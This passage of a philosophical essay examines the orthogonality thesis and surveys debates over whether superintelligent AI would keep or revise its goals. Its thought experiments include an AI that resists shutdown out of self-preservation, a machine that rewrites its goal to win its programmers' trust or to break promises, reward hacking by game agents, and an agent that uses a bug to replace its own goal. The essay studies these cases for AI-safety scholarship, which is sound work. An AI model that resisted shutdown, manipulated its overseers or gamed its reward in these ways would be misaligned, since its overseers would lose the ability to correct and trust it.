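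Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and excludes two groups of goals, neither of which includes making paperclips. Goals in the first group refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. Goals in the second are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

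### Future Tuesdays

John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) helps to explain why Bostrom avoids the word "rationality". Philosophers sometimes call a person irrational for wanting above all to count the world's blades of grass. Economists generally do not judge what people want, only whether they order their wants consistently and act accordingly. Bostrom's use of "intelligence" is closer to the economists' use of "rationality", but it also requires skill. Someone who pursues consistent wants unskillfully could be rational to an economist without being intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

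The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a character who shows what this choice of word leaves out. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over a pinprick on Monday, even though he minds the pain as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. Parfit argues that this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, because he may be excellent at predicting events and making plans.

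The example works only if the indifference is part of what the man wants. Suppose he wanted his whole life to contain as little pain as possible, and still booked operations for Tuesdays to spare himself pinpricks on Mondays. He would be choosing bad means to his own end, and would be less intelligent by Bostrom's definition. Under this definition, a preference can therefore be criticized for defeating other things the agent wants. The definition leaves out Parfit's criticism that a preference can be mistaken even if it fits with all the others.

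### Hume on reason and desire

Bostrom compares the thesis to a view of David Hume's. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Mathematical reasoning concerns relations between ideas. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay his debts or go to market, and without some such wish he would not act on the total. People learn what causes what by reasoning, but they do not care about the connection if they are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. In each case the impulse comes from a desire, or "passion", and reason only directs it. Hume writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argues that it cannot hold a passion back either, since that would take an impulse in the opposite direction.

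Hume adds that a passion, like thirst, does not represent anything, so it cannot be false. People can call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that will not work, but even then the mistake is in the judgement. For example, someone who wants a fruit because it looks delicious stops wanting it on learning that it tastes foul. But a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger may have made no mistake that reason could correct, and by this standard Parfit's man and the paperclip maker have made none either.

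The modern Humean theory of motivation holds that a belief never moves anyone without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) calls it probably still the dominant view, though Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Thomas Scanlon and others reject it. Some opponents think believing one ought to keep a promise moves a person directly. Others think the belief produces a desire that then helps to move the person. Everyday experience gives these opponents some support. Michael Huemer's blog post *Moral Motivation* points out that people sometimes want to do something but hold back because they judge it unjust or dishonourable.

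Hume thought that in such cases people mistake calm desires for reason, because desires such as kindness to children or a general wish for good stir so little feeling. This may be right, but if a Humean counts whatever moves a person as a desire, the theory becomes true by definition and gives no independent support to Bostrom's thesis.

Bostrom uses Hume to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at certain beliefs, perhaps about what is right, and that those beliefs would give it certain motives. If Hume is correct, beliefs alone could not give it those motives.

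### If Hume is wrong

Bostrom does not rely on Hume, and describes three ways for the thesis to hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

- **Stronger desires.** An agent might have standing desires that override any motive its beliefs produce. Danaher expects a staunch moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, to reply that moral beliefs would override everything else. This would be an unusual position. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that contemporary philosophers, apparently without exception, deny that moral motivation is ordinarily overriding.
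- **Missing beliefs.** High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Danaher finds this harder to defeat, because Bostrom needs only the possibility of an agent that is very good at getting what it wants but lacks true beliefs of this one kind. Such an agent could presumably still predict people's moral behavior, by forming beliefs about what they think is right.
- **An alien design.** Engineers might build a highly capable system with nothing in it that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Danaher has trouble imagining one. Armstrong's working definition of a goal makes it easier, because it refers only to behavior: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a system ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals.

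All three make it hard to rule out a highly intelligent agent with a terrible goal, but they do not show how common such agents would be.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's argument is more constructive. Armstrong thinks that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be better, meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. The paper keeps the established words but treats "superintelligence" as a synonym for "superefficient algorithm". Its restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, leaving out the two excluded groups. Armstrong does not argue separately about less intelligent agents, since it is always possible to make an agent stupider. The argument has four main steps:

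1. **In theory.** A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, pursues whatever reward signal it receives. On paper, then, every such goal has a supremely intelligent agent to go with it.
2. **In the physical world.** Nobody could run AIXI, but suppose that a similar super-agent had the task of designing a physically possible AI to pursue some goal G. If the super-agent could succeed in the thought experiment, then the AI it designed could exist, even though the designer could not.
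3. **At human level.** If people can build human-level AI at all, they can probably give it any goal that some human being has had, and human beings have included saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. They could also make a final goal of something that people do only as a means, such as assembling cars for wages.
4. **Above human level.** Suppose that people can build an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the best one for G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G.

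The theoretical step covers fewer goals than it seems to. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's supremacy depends on the choice of reference machine, and Yudkowsky notes that a computable version of AIXI can have goals only about its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and not directly about, say, creating diamonds. The super-agent step works only if an efficient design for G exists, since even a perfect designer could not find one otherwise. Armstrong's best support here is a list of what a sceptic would have to believe, including that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not design an efficient algorithm with goal G, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. For a goal like making paperclips, both are very hard to believe.

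Armstrong thinks the thesis is most open to challenge for intelligence above human level. The rival view, which he calls convergence, is that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Its defenders must hold that people who try to build a superintelligence with goal G will nearly always fail, even if they know about the convergence and try to prevent it. They must also deny that anyone could build an oracle. This second claim is probably easier to defend than Armstrong suggests, because a critic could accept that superintelligent question-answerers are possible but doubt that people could build one with no aims of its own affecting its answers.

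Armstrong also observes that the convergence view sounds plausible when it concerns "rational beings" who follow the same morality, but seems ridiculous when it is phrased as the claim that "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task". This is a useful warning about vocabulary, but it applies to both wordings, because "rational being" suggests a person, "algorithm" suggests a tool, and neither suggestion is evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

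### Is the thesis true by definition?

Armstrong concedes that some readers will find the orthogonality thesis too obvious to need a defence, but replies that a surprising number of people deny it. A more serious complaint is that Bostrom has made the thesis true by definition, since intelligence implies nothing about ends if it is only skill in choosing means.

The complaint is partly right. Skill and goals could be separate in meaning and still be connected in every mind that could work. Height, for example, is defined without mentioning weight, so the idea of a man who is two metres tall and weighs ten kilograms is not contradictory, but such a man could not live.

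Yudkowsky intends the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition", and gives it a weak and a strong form. If aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. The weak form is that some possible agent would do the same work because it wanted paperclips. The strong form is that such an agent need not be more complicated or less capable than people working for the money. The strong form would be false if the agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it worse at planning.

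According to Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), a refutation would have to show that an agent cannot have, or cannot learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* suggests that this could be true of modeling social behavior, which perhaps no system can do well without some genuine sense of social responsibility.

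Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes an objection of this sort. Any realistic situation has too many possible outcomes for a physical computer to evaluate, so an intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant. Large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from, and Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. The objection rests on a claim about computation, so a definition cannot settle it. But it seems to show only that a capable system must have some values, and perhaps that it must represent human values. It does not show that the system must pursue them. Heylighen also says that language models get their goals from users' prompts, which suggests that one model can use the same skill for many different ends.

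### Four claims of rising strength

Writers use the word "orthogonality" for at least four claims:

1. Skill in choosing means does not logically entail any end.
2. An agent with great skill and a bad end is possible.
3. People can build such an agent.
4. People are likely to build such an agent.

Bostrom's definition establishes only that a level of intelligence does not entail a particular goal. Showing that the agent is possible requires an argument about algorithms and physics, and Armstrong's is a good one. Whether the agent is possible may depend on its environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes cases in which a particular environment makes a goal and a level of intelligence incompatible. These cases count against the claim that the two can be combined in every environment, but not against the weaker claim that they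 can be combined in some.

Dung supports the claim that people can build such an agent by appealing to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward function that its designers supply. Designers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including one that makes no sense as a goal. Some systems that play video games, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its makers intended. If the reward function determines the system's final goal, as Dung thinks it does in one reasonable sense of "goal", then skill and goals already vary separately. Dung leaves open whether this extends to the wide range of complex tasks a superintelligence could perform, or to systems that learn in other ways.

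How likely people are to build an agent with a bad goal depends on what developers want, how well their methods work and what mistakes they make. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) warns that being able to build something "doesn't mean that it should be expected we will". Developers mostly want their systems to have acceptable values, and some evidence suggests that they influence which values the systems have. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 language models and found that most favoured benevolence, security and self-direction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values, and attributed this to training that makes them stable and controllable tools.

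Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), cite growing evidence that more capable models agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to deliberate safety training rather than to intelligence itself, and say that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. These findings are stronger evidence about current models than about a superintelligence, partly because a model can give benevolent answers without having benevolence as a final goal.

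### From possible to likely

Bostrom's wording makes it easy to move from the weakest claim to the strongest. The 2012 paper describes axes along which agents "can freely vary". The 2014 book, in a passage that *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes, calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables". In statistics, two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is much more than Bostrom's arguments show. Bostrom also says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This claim about which goals are likely needs separate evidence.

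Other writers argue similarly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) begins with the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. Two sentences later, it concludes that an artificial general intelligence "will employ its intelligence to achieve its goals" and will not decide that they are pointless. Myers and Everett say that the thesis is fully compatible with a correlation between intelligence and good values, but later write that an agent's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals, which would be false if that correlation exists.

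*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* finds the same slide in remarks by the AI safety educator Robert Miles, who asks why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible goals. This argument would be strong if developers picked goals at random, but they don't, so its strength depends on how far their methods miss the goals they intend. In an informal poll the post describes, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small to show how common the stronger reading is, but they suggest that the thesis is easy to misread.

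Some authors state the claims more carefully. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, reconstructs his argument with a separate premise that a machine is unlikely to share human values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says only that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. Armstrong's lesson for AI designers is likewise mainly a warning that intelligence is not enough to ensure good goals. The forum post goes too far in saying that a claim this weak has almost no practical relevance, because the claim is still a reason not to skip safety work on the assumption that a smarter machine will be kinder.

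### Does the definition predict behavior?

Defenders of Bostrom's definition say he chose it because it helps predict what a system will do. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that can build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that enclose a star to collect its energy. The agent's power does not depend on whether philosophers call it intelligent or call its ends reasonable.

Skill in choosing means is worth studying, but we can predict little from skill alone. An excellent chess player will probably win, but only if the player is trying to. Bostrom therefore suggests looking at what a machine's designers intended or, if the machine copies a human mind, at that person. He also suggests looking for means that would serve almost any goal, which allows some prediction even when the goal is unknown.

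A system may also fail to use skills it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found that most of the models they tested could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one part of a larger task. They treat this gap as a lack of goal-directedness, meaning willingness to use one's abilities for a goal, rather than a lack of ability. Newer models may behave differently, but predicting what a system will do still requires knowing its skill, its goal and how fully it applies the skill to the goal. If some skills turn out to require particular goals, a definition that separates skills from goals will also omit information useful for prediction.

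None of this explains why the skill should be called "intelligence". Armstrong keeps the word because it is well established, even though "efficiency" would be clearer. That is a weak reason if the word misleads people, and Myers and Everett have evidence that it might. Across nine studies with 3,895 participants, they found that people inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from an AI's intelligence. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI as more moral after reading that a breakthrough had made it more intelligent, though they also rated it as more dangerous.

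## Intelligence that can question its own goals

An agent can be good at choosing means to a goal without being able to judge the goal itself. Müller and Cannon argue that in the standard argument for existential risk, "intelligence" must include the ability to judge goals for the first premise to be true, and must exclude it for the second. They accept both premises on these readings, but think the conclusion doesn't follow because the word has a different meaning in each.

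### The argument with its meanings marked

Müller and Cannon mark the meanings with letters, g for general intelligence and i for instrumental intelligence:

1. Superintelligent(g) AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence(i) can go with any goals.

This argument for existential risk requires a machine that has enough general intelligence to escape control and can have any goal. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, doesn't show that such a machine is possible, because it concerns only instrumental intelligence. General intelligence plausibly includes instrumental intelligence, but Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then hold for only part of the machine's intelligence.

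Bostrom uses both meanings. He defines superintelligence by comparison with the whole of human intellect, but his orthogonality thesis concerns only skill in choosing means.

The argument becomes valid if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes "any level of intelligence(g) can go with any goals". They find this hard to believe, because people can think about their goals and give them up, sometimes for ethical reasons. Even someone raised to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing, and a machine that far exceeds people in every field should be able to do the same.

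If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the first premise becomes "superintelligent(i) AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control". They grant that such a machine is possible but doubt that it would be an existential risk. Programs such as AlphaGo are already far better than people at finding winning moves in Go, and they pose no threat to anyone.

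### Stepping outside the task

Müller and Cannon use "frame" to mean the range of things relevant to a problem. A chess program's frame is the board. An adult playing chess with a young child can step outside that frame. The adult can let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game, or stop playing to deal with something more important.

They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order and stay alive, and his problem doesn't change during the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that calling both problem solvers misses the difference between optimising within one frame and moving among many.

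This comparison supports their case less than it seems to. A general who gives up a battle for the sake of the war has revised an instrumental goal and kept the goal it served. She would be questioning her final goal only if she asked whether winning the war, or whatever she hoped to gain by winning it, was worthwhile.

Still, the machines in stories about AI risk do change frames. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagines a computer whose goal is to maximise its chess performance. It realises that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help, and it might conclude that killing all humans is the safest course. Stuart Russell similarly argues that a robot sent for coffee would protect itself, since it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Müller and Cannon think that this extends instrumental intelligence into general intelligence. They see no reason why a chess computer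 that can consider its electricity supply could not also ask whether chess matters.

### Bribery, murder and promises

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved Go program. Believers in the standard argument expect it to have some thoughts that go beyond the game, such as that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they do not expect it to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that world domination may involve suffering, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first group of thoughts and exclude the second.

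In a forum discussion of *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, started by one of the paper's two authors, a commenter offers a case where the line is not arbitrary. In this case, you learn for certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious simulations. You are playing white in a game of Go. If white wins, the prisoners go free, and if black wins, they are tortured forever. You would readily consider bribery and worse, and you would care about promises only so far as your reputation affected the game. You could understand every thought on Müller and Cannon's second list, but few of them would influence you. The commenter argues that a program could be in this position permanently if only Go mattered to it.

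The single-mindedness makes sense in this case because a decent person would care about the prisoners, so the case doesn't show that such a program could exist. It does suggest sorting the thoughts by whether they affect the program's chances of winning, as the first group does and most of the second does not.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the fullest reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He regards all intelligence as instrumental because he can't think of any aspect of it that would not serve some goal.

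Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which an intelligent machine might keep a bad goal, and rejected them all on the ground that people do sometimes reflect on goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström considers each in turn:

- *The machine is unable to reflect on its goals.* He rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition has the intellectual abilities that people have.
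- *It is able to, but does not.* He leaves this open. A superintelligence will constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, but how often it reconsiders its final goals may depend on its design.
- *It reflects but never revises.* He thinks this is nearly right, and that revision would be rare outside some special situations.
- *It revises its goals but does not act on the new ones.* He rejects this too, because an AI's goal just is what it acts to achieve.

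Häggström's answer to the second possibility is stronger than it may look, because Müller and Cannon show only that some general intelligences reflect on and revise their goals, not that all do. A commenter in the forum discussion suggests that a machine might be too busy to think about ethics until thirty million years after it had destroyed all life and proved every theorem about Go, and only then conclude that Go didn't matter.

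### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the claim that only some thoughts are "accessible" to the Go program. A proposition is weakly accessible if the program can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the program can also conclude that it is true. Everything on Müller and Cannon's list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since people can consider it. But greater intelligence can make a proposition less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

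He applies this to the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and the program's intelligence keeps the program from accepting it.

This works only if the program's own goal determines what the words mean. In the forum discussion, one of the authors explains that "utility", in another item on the list, meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Häggström considers such readings and agrees that the program could discover that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, but he doubts that it would care. The distinction between considering and accepting a thought like this one therefore matters little to the dispute, which is about whether accepting it would change what the program does.

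*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions as poorly as some stories about AI assume. It reports asking what a superintelligent computer would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and being told that it would not give people tumours to speed up research. It also points out that a simple agent can learn to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests, but that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. These examples are good evidence that such machines would understand what people want, but weaker evidence that they would want the same thing.

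### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström's main reason for expecting goals to last is what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to it. This applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely drop instrumental goals that stop being useful.

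Suppose the paperclip maker wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, because it has not yet changed its goal. Keeping the old goal will almost always produce more. In a response to Müller and Cannon three years later, Dung likewise says that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal but might have no motive to change it.

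This reasoning assumes that the agent judges its future in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Take an agent that can score between 0 and 1 each year and expects to score 0.6 for the next ten years if it keeps its goal. It can instead adopt a trivial goal, which it would satisfy completely every year while doing nothing for the old one. Its choice depends on how it adds up the years:

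| How the agent judges the future | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it changes its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing how the change would affect its actions | 6 | 0 | Keep |
| By whichever goal it will have each year | 6 | 10 | Change |
| By its present goal, ignoring how the change would affect its actions | 6 | 6 | Either |

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug. The bug lets the agent type a command instead of a move and replace its goal with one that always gives full marks. They conclude that the ability to rewrite goals is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goal, as in the first row. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier proved that an agent would not change its goal, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only for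 a strict gain.

The two kinds of agent may be equally good at predicting and planning. They differ in which goal they use to judge the results, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee goal-content integrity. Designers might also choose a goal that doesn't lead the agent to resist changes to it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a mathematical procedure for converting goals of a certain basic type into goals under which an agent accepts updates.

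### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes this kind of rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer needs means to it. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that there is no time at which such an agent has the goal but fails to take the required means.

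A critic in a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples in reply. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The paper implies that she can rationally leave the button unpressed, because by the second day she will no longer want a blue wall. The critic says that deciding not to press it is irrational, because at that moment she still wants the wall blue and is choosing to prevent that.

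On what philosophers call the wide-scope view, someone who has an end but does not intend the means she believes necessary can become coherent by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* reports the objection that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two.

The critic seems right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still wants that tomorrow. The timing argument is more convincing for an agent whose goals matter to it only while it has them. One of the paper's authors says in the discussion that the argument is narrow. A superintelligence might preserve its goals for another reason, such as how people build it, but we should not expect this from instrumental rationality alone.

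### When changing a goal serves the goal

Bostrom lists four situations in which even an agent that judges everything by its present goal has reason to change it. The agent may want others to see that it has a certain goal, so that they will trust it. Others may care what its goals are, and reward or punish it accordingly. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Or part of its goal may take up so much storage, and be relevant so rarely, that dropping it saves resources.

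*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, develops the first of these with a game. The machine promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Suppose her help is worth 100 paperclips to the machine and the reward uses up 30. Once she has helped, the machine can keep its promise and have 70 left, or break it and keep all 100. It would break it, so Alice refuses to help and the machine gets nothing. But suppose the machine first changes its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 50 paperclips, and lets Alice see the change. Breaking the promise is now worth only 50 to it, so it will give Alice the reward. She therefore helps, and the machine gains 70 paperclips, which is also a success by its old goal.

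The paper gives three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases: the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. The second condition fails for a machine that has become far more powerful than any other agent. A machine with a few powerful neighbours will probably change its goal somewhat. Among many closely matched rivals, a machine might have to give up almost all of its original goal to survive, and the survivors could end up with nearly the same goals.

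In the paper's opening story, a paperclip-making machine with roughly human intelligence worries that its programmers will turn it off. It knows they would not believe a promise to look after them, so it changes its goal to give half the weight to their wishes. Later it gives one-third of the weight each to paperclips, the programmers and humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. This encouraging outcome depends on the machine being vulnerable for long enough and on the programmers being able to see its real goal. The ability to rewrite goals also makes trust harder, because an agent that has changed its goal once might have arranged to change it back.

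Häggström adds a case of blackmail in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maker obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

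In the games with Alice and the captor, the agent changes its goal only because the change serves the old one. Müller and Cannon's argument requires an agent that changes its goal because it concludes that the new one is more worthwhile. The only item on Bostrom's list that comes close is the agent that already wants better goals.

### Why people revise their goals

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker could not see, by some more fundamental standard, that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if a machine switched goals for this reason, making paperclips could never have been its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

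This answer makes final goals stable by definition, because however an agent changes its mind, someone can describe a deeper goal that it had all along. Häggström concedes "a bit of circularity", since his answer assumes that final goals can be stable, which is part of the theory he is defending. He says the theory could fail if morality is objective and any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover it and act on it.

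Humans are the obvious counterexample because they change their goals, and defenders of the orthogonality thesis explain this in several ways. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they do not know exactly what those goals are, but he accepts that people sometimes change them knowingly. For example, someone who does not yet care about children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Häggström sees human flexibility partly as a symptom of confusion, and says that a drug addict who robs his own mother is among the humans who come closest to being as dedicated as a paperclip maker.

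Dung offers two further answers. The first is that the human equivalent of a final goal may be a basic drive, such as the drive to eat or breathe, which people do not revise. This preserves the analogy but makes most of what people care about instrumental, and hunger strikers show that other concerns can override even the drive to eat. The second is that training may fix the goals of many AI systems independently of their reasoning, while human goals may not be fixed this way. This answer seems more promising, but it is a claim about how people build AI and may be true of only some systems.

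Müller and Cannon themselves mention that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. This may be the most important difference between people and the paperclip maker. Someone who doubts whether money is worth a life's work usually also cares about friends, health or being useful, and can judge the pursuit of money by these. The paperclip maker has only one final goal, so it has nothing else to judge paperclips by. If this is right, human experience is good evidence about machines with many competing goals but poor evidence about machines with one. It would also mean that conclusions about the paperclip maker may not apply to an AI whose goals are as mixed as a person's.

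### Where reflection might lead

If a superintelligence would revise its goals, Müller and Cannon would be right that general intelligence cannot be combined with just any goal. But the conclusion about risk would still follow if some dangerous goals survived reflection.

A commenter in the forum discussion of their paper imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Each might drop many confused beliefs and still prefer their own country, because the preference came from history and not from an argument. Häggström, using a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a goal moving through the space of possible goals as the agent revises it. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere. If intelligence leads every agent to the same correct morality, there is only one place where it can settle. There could also be a moderate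 number of such places, and designers would then have to find out which are good for people and start the AI near one of those.

Müller and Cannon assume only that the results of reflection are not random. They do not claim that reflection would make AI safe, and they think there are some arguments that human extinction is ethically the best solution. They add that extinction might come about without harming anyone, and that it would then be odd to call it a risk.

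### What a repair costs

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the standard argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If relativism were true, reflection could never reveal that a goal was bad, so the orthogonality thesis would hold for general intelligence too. They object that "existential risk" would then mean only a risk according to the speaker's own ethics, and people could not discuss whether somebody else's ethics was better. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical that morality is objective yet discusses ethics almost daily.

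Their other assumption is that a machine might see what is right and have no motive to do it. They think anyone who assumes this can discard the orthogonality thesis. But as Dung points out, the thesis concerns what an agent wants, so such a machine would be an example of it.

A third repair is to change the vocabulary. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" for accepting a goal and optimising within it, and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal merits optimisation. It considers the objection that wisdom is just more intelligence, because a truly intelligent agent would look further ahead and avoid irreversible losses whatever its goal was. It replies that an agent that never questions its goal can still have unimpaired intelligence, but admits that the boundary between the two is not sharp. Using separate terms removes the ambiguity from the second premise. The first premise must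 then be that intelligence without wisdom is enough to escape human control.

That is the main drawback of the repair, and defenders of the standard argument can probably accept it. Writers do equivocate when they define superintelligence by comparison with people and then rely on a definition that covers only means. But the abilities that would make a machine hard to control, such as engineering, planning and persuasion, can all serve a fixed goal. Müller and Cannon suspect that a purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited, because the ability to change frames brings with it the ability to question goals. Häggström can accept that link, because a machine may be able to question its goal and never find a reason to give it up.

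Defenders lose some support for the first premise. Humans prove that general intelligence can exist, but because they have both abilities together, they do not prove that either could reach a human level alone. Defenders must add that the machine judges new goals by its present one, which depends on its design. They may also have to say only that superintelligent AI could escape control, whereas in Müller and Cannon's version it would. One of the two agrees in the forum discussion that "would" may be stronger than the argument needs.

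Häggström puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 10 per cent, based on other considerations that fill a book. Müller and Cannon give no figure, but they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Such a machine might be as hard to switch off as a general superintelligence, although they would not call it one.

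## Intelligence that includes moral knowledge

Müller and Cannon argue that a general intelligence would examine its goals, but they do not say what it would conclude. Convergent morality is the view that, through such examination, every sufficiently intelligent agent would reach the same correct moral beliefs and act on them. On this view, the paperclip maker would realize that turning people into paperclips is wrong and stop. Developers would not have to give a superintelligence good goals, because it would acquire them by thinking.

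### Truth, knowledge and motive

The best argument for convergent morality has three premises, each of which corresponds to a position in moral philosophy:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants. This is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn which moral claims are true. Dung describes this as the denial of moral scepticism. Häggström calls it moral cognitivism, although philosophers usually use that term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.
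3. Anyone who knows what is right is moved to do it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.

If all three claims are true, a superintelligence acts well. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute every part of it. His earlier paper *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examined moral realism as a challenge to Bostrom's account of AI goals.

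His example of the Go program shows why the argument needs all three. Suppose the program considers whether killing everyone would be bad, where "bad" means breaking more of the Ten Commandments. It could easily work out that the answer is yes, and then treat that answer as irrelevant to winning at Go. Moral realism would help if the Ten Commandments were the true morality, because the program would then be overlooking a fact, not just declining to share someone's standard. But the program must also be able to discover that fact, and if it does so without caring, it will go on killing people to win at Go.

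The third premise also has to be stronger than internalism usually is. In Häggström's version, the agent must act on what it knows, whereas many internalists claim only that a moral judgement gives the agent some motive, which other motives can outweigh. A Go program that was slightly reluctant to kill might still kill if that let it win enough games.

### Consistency and Caligula

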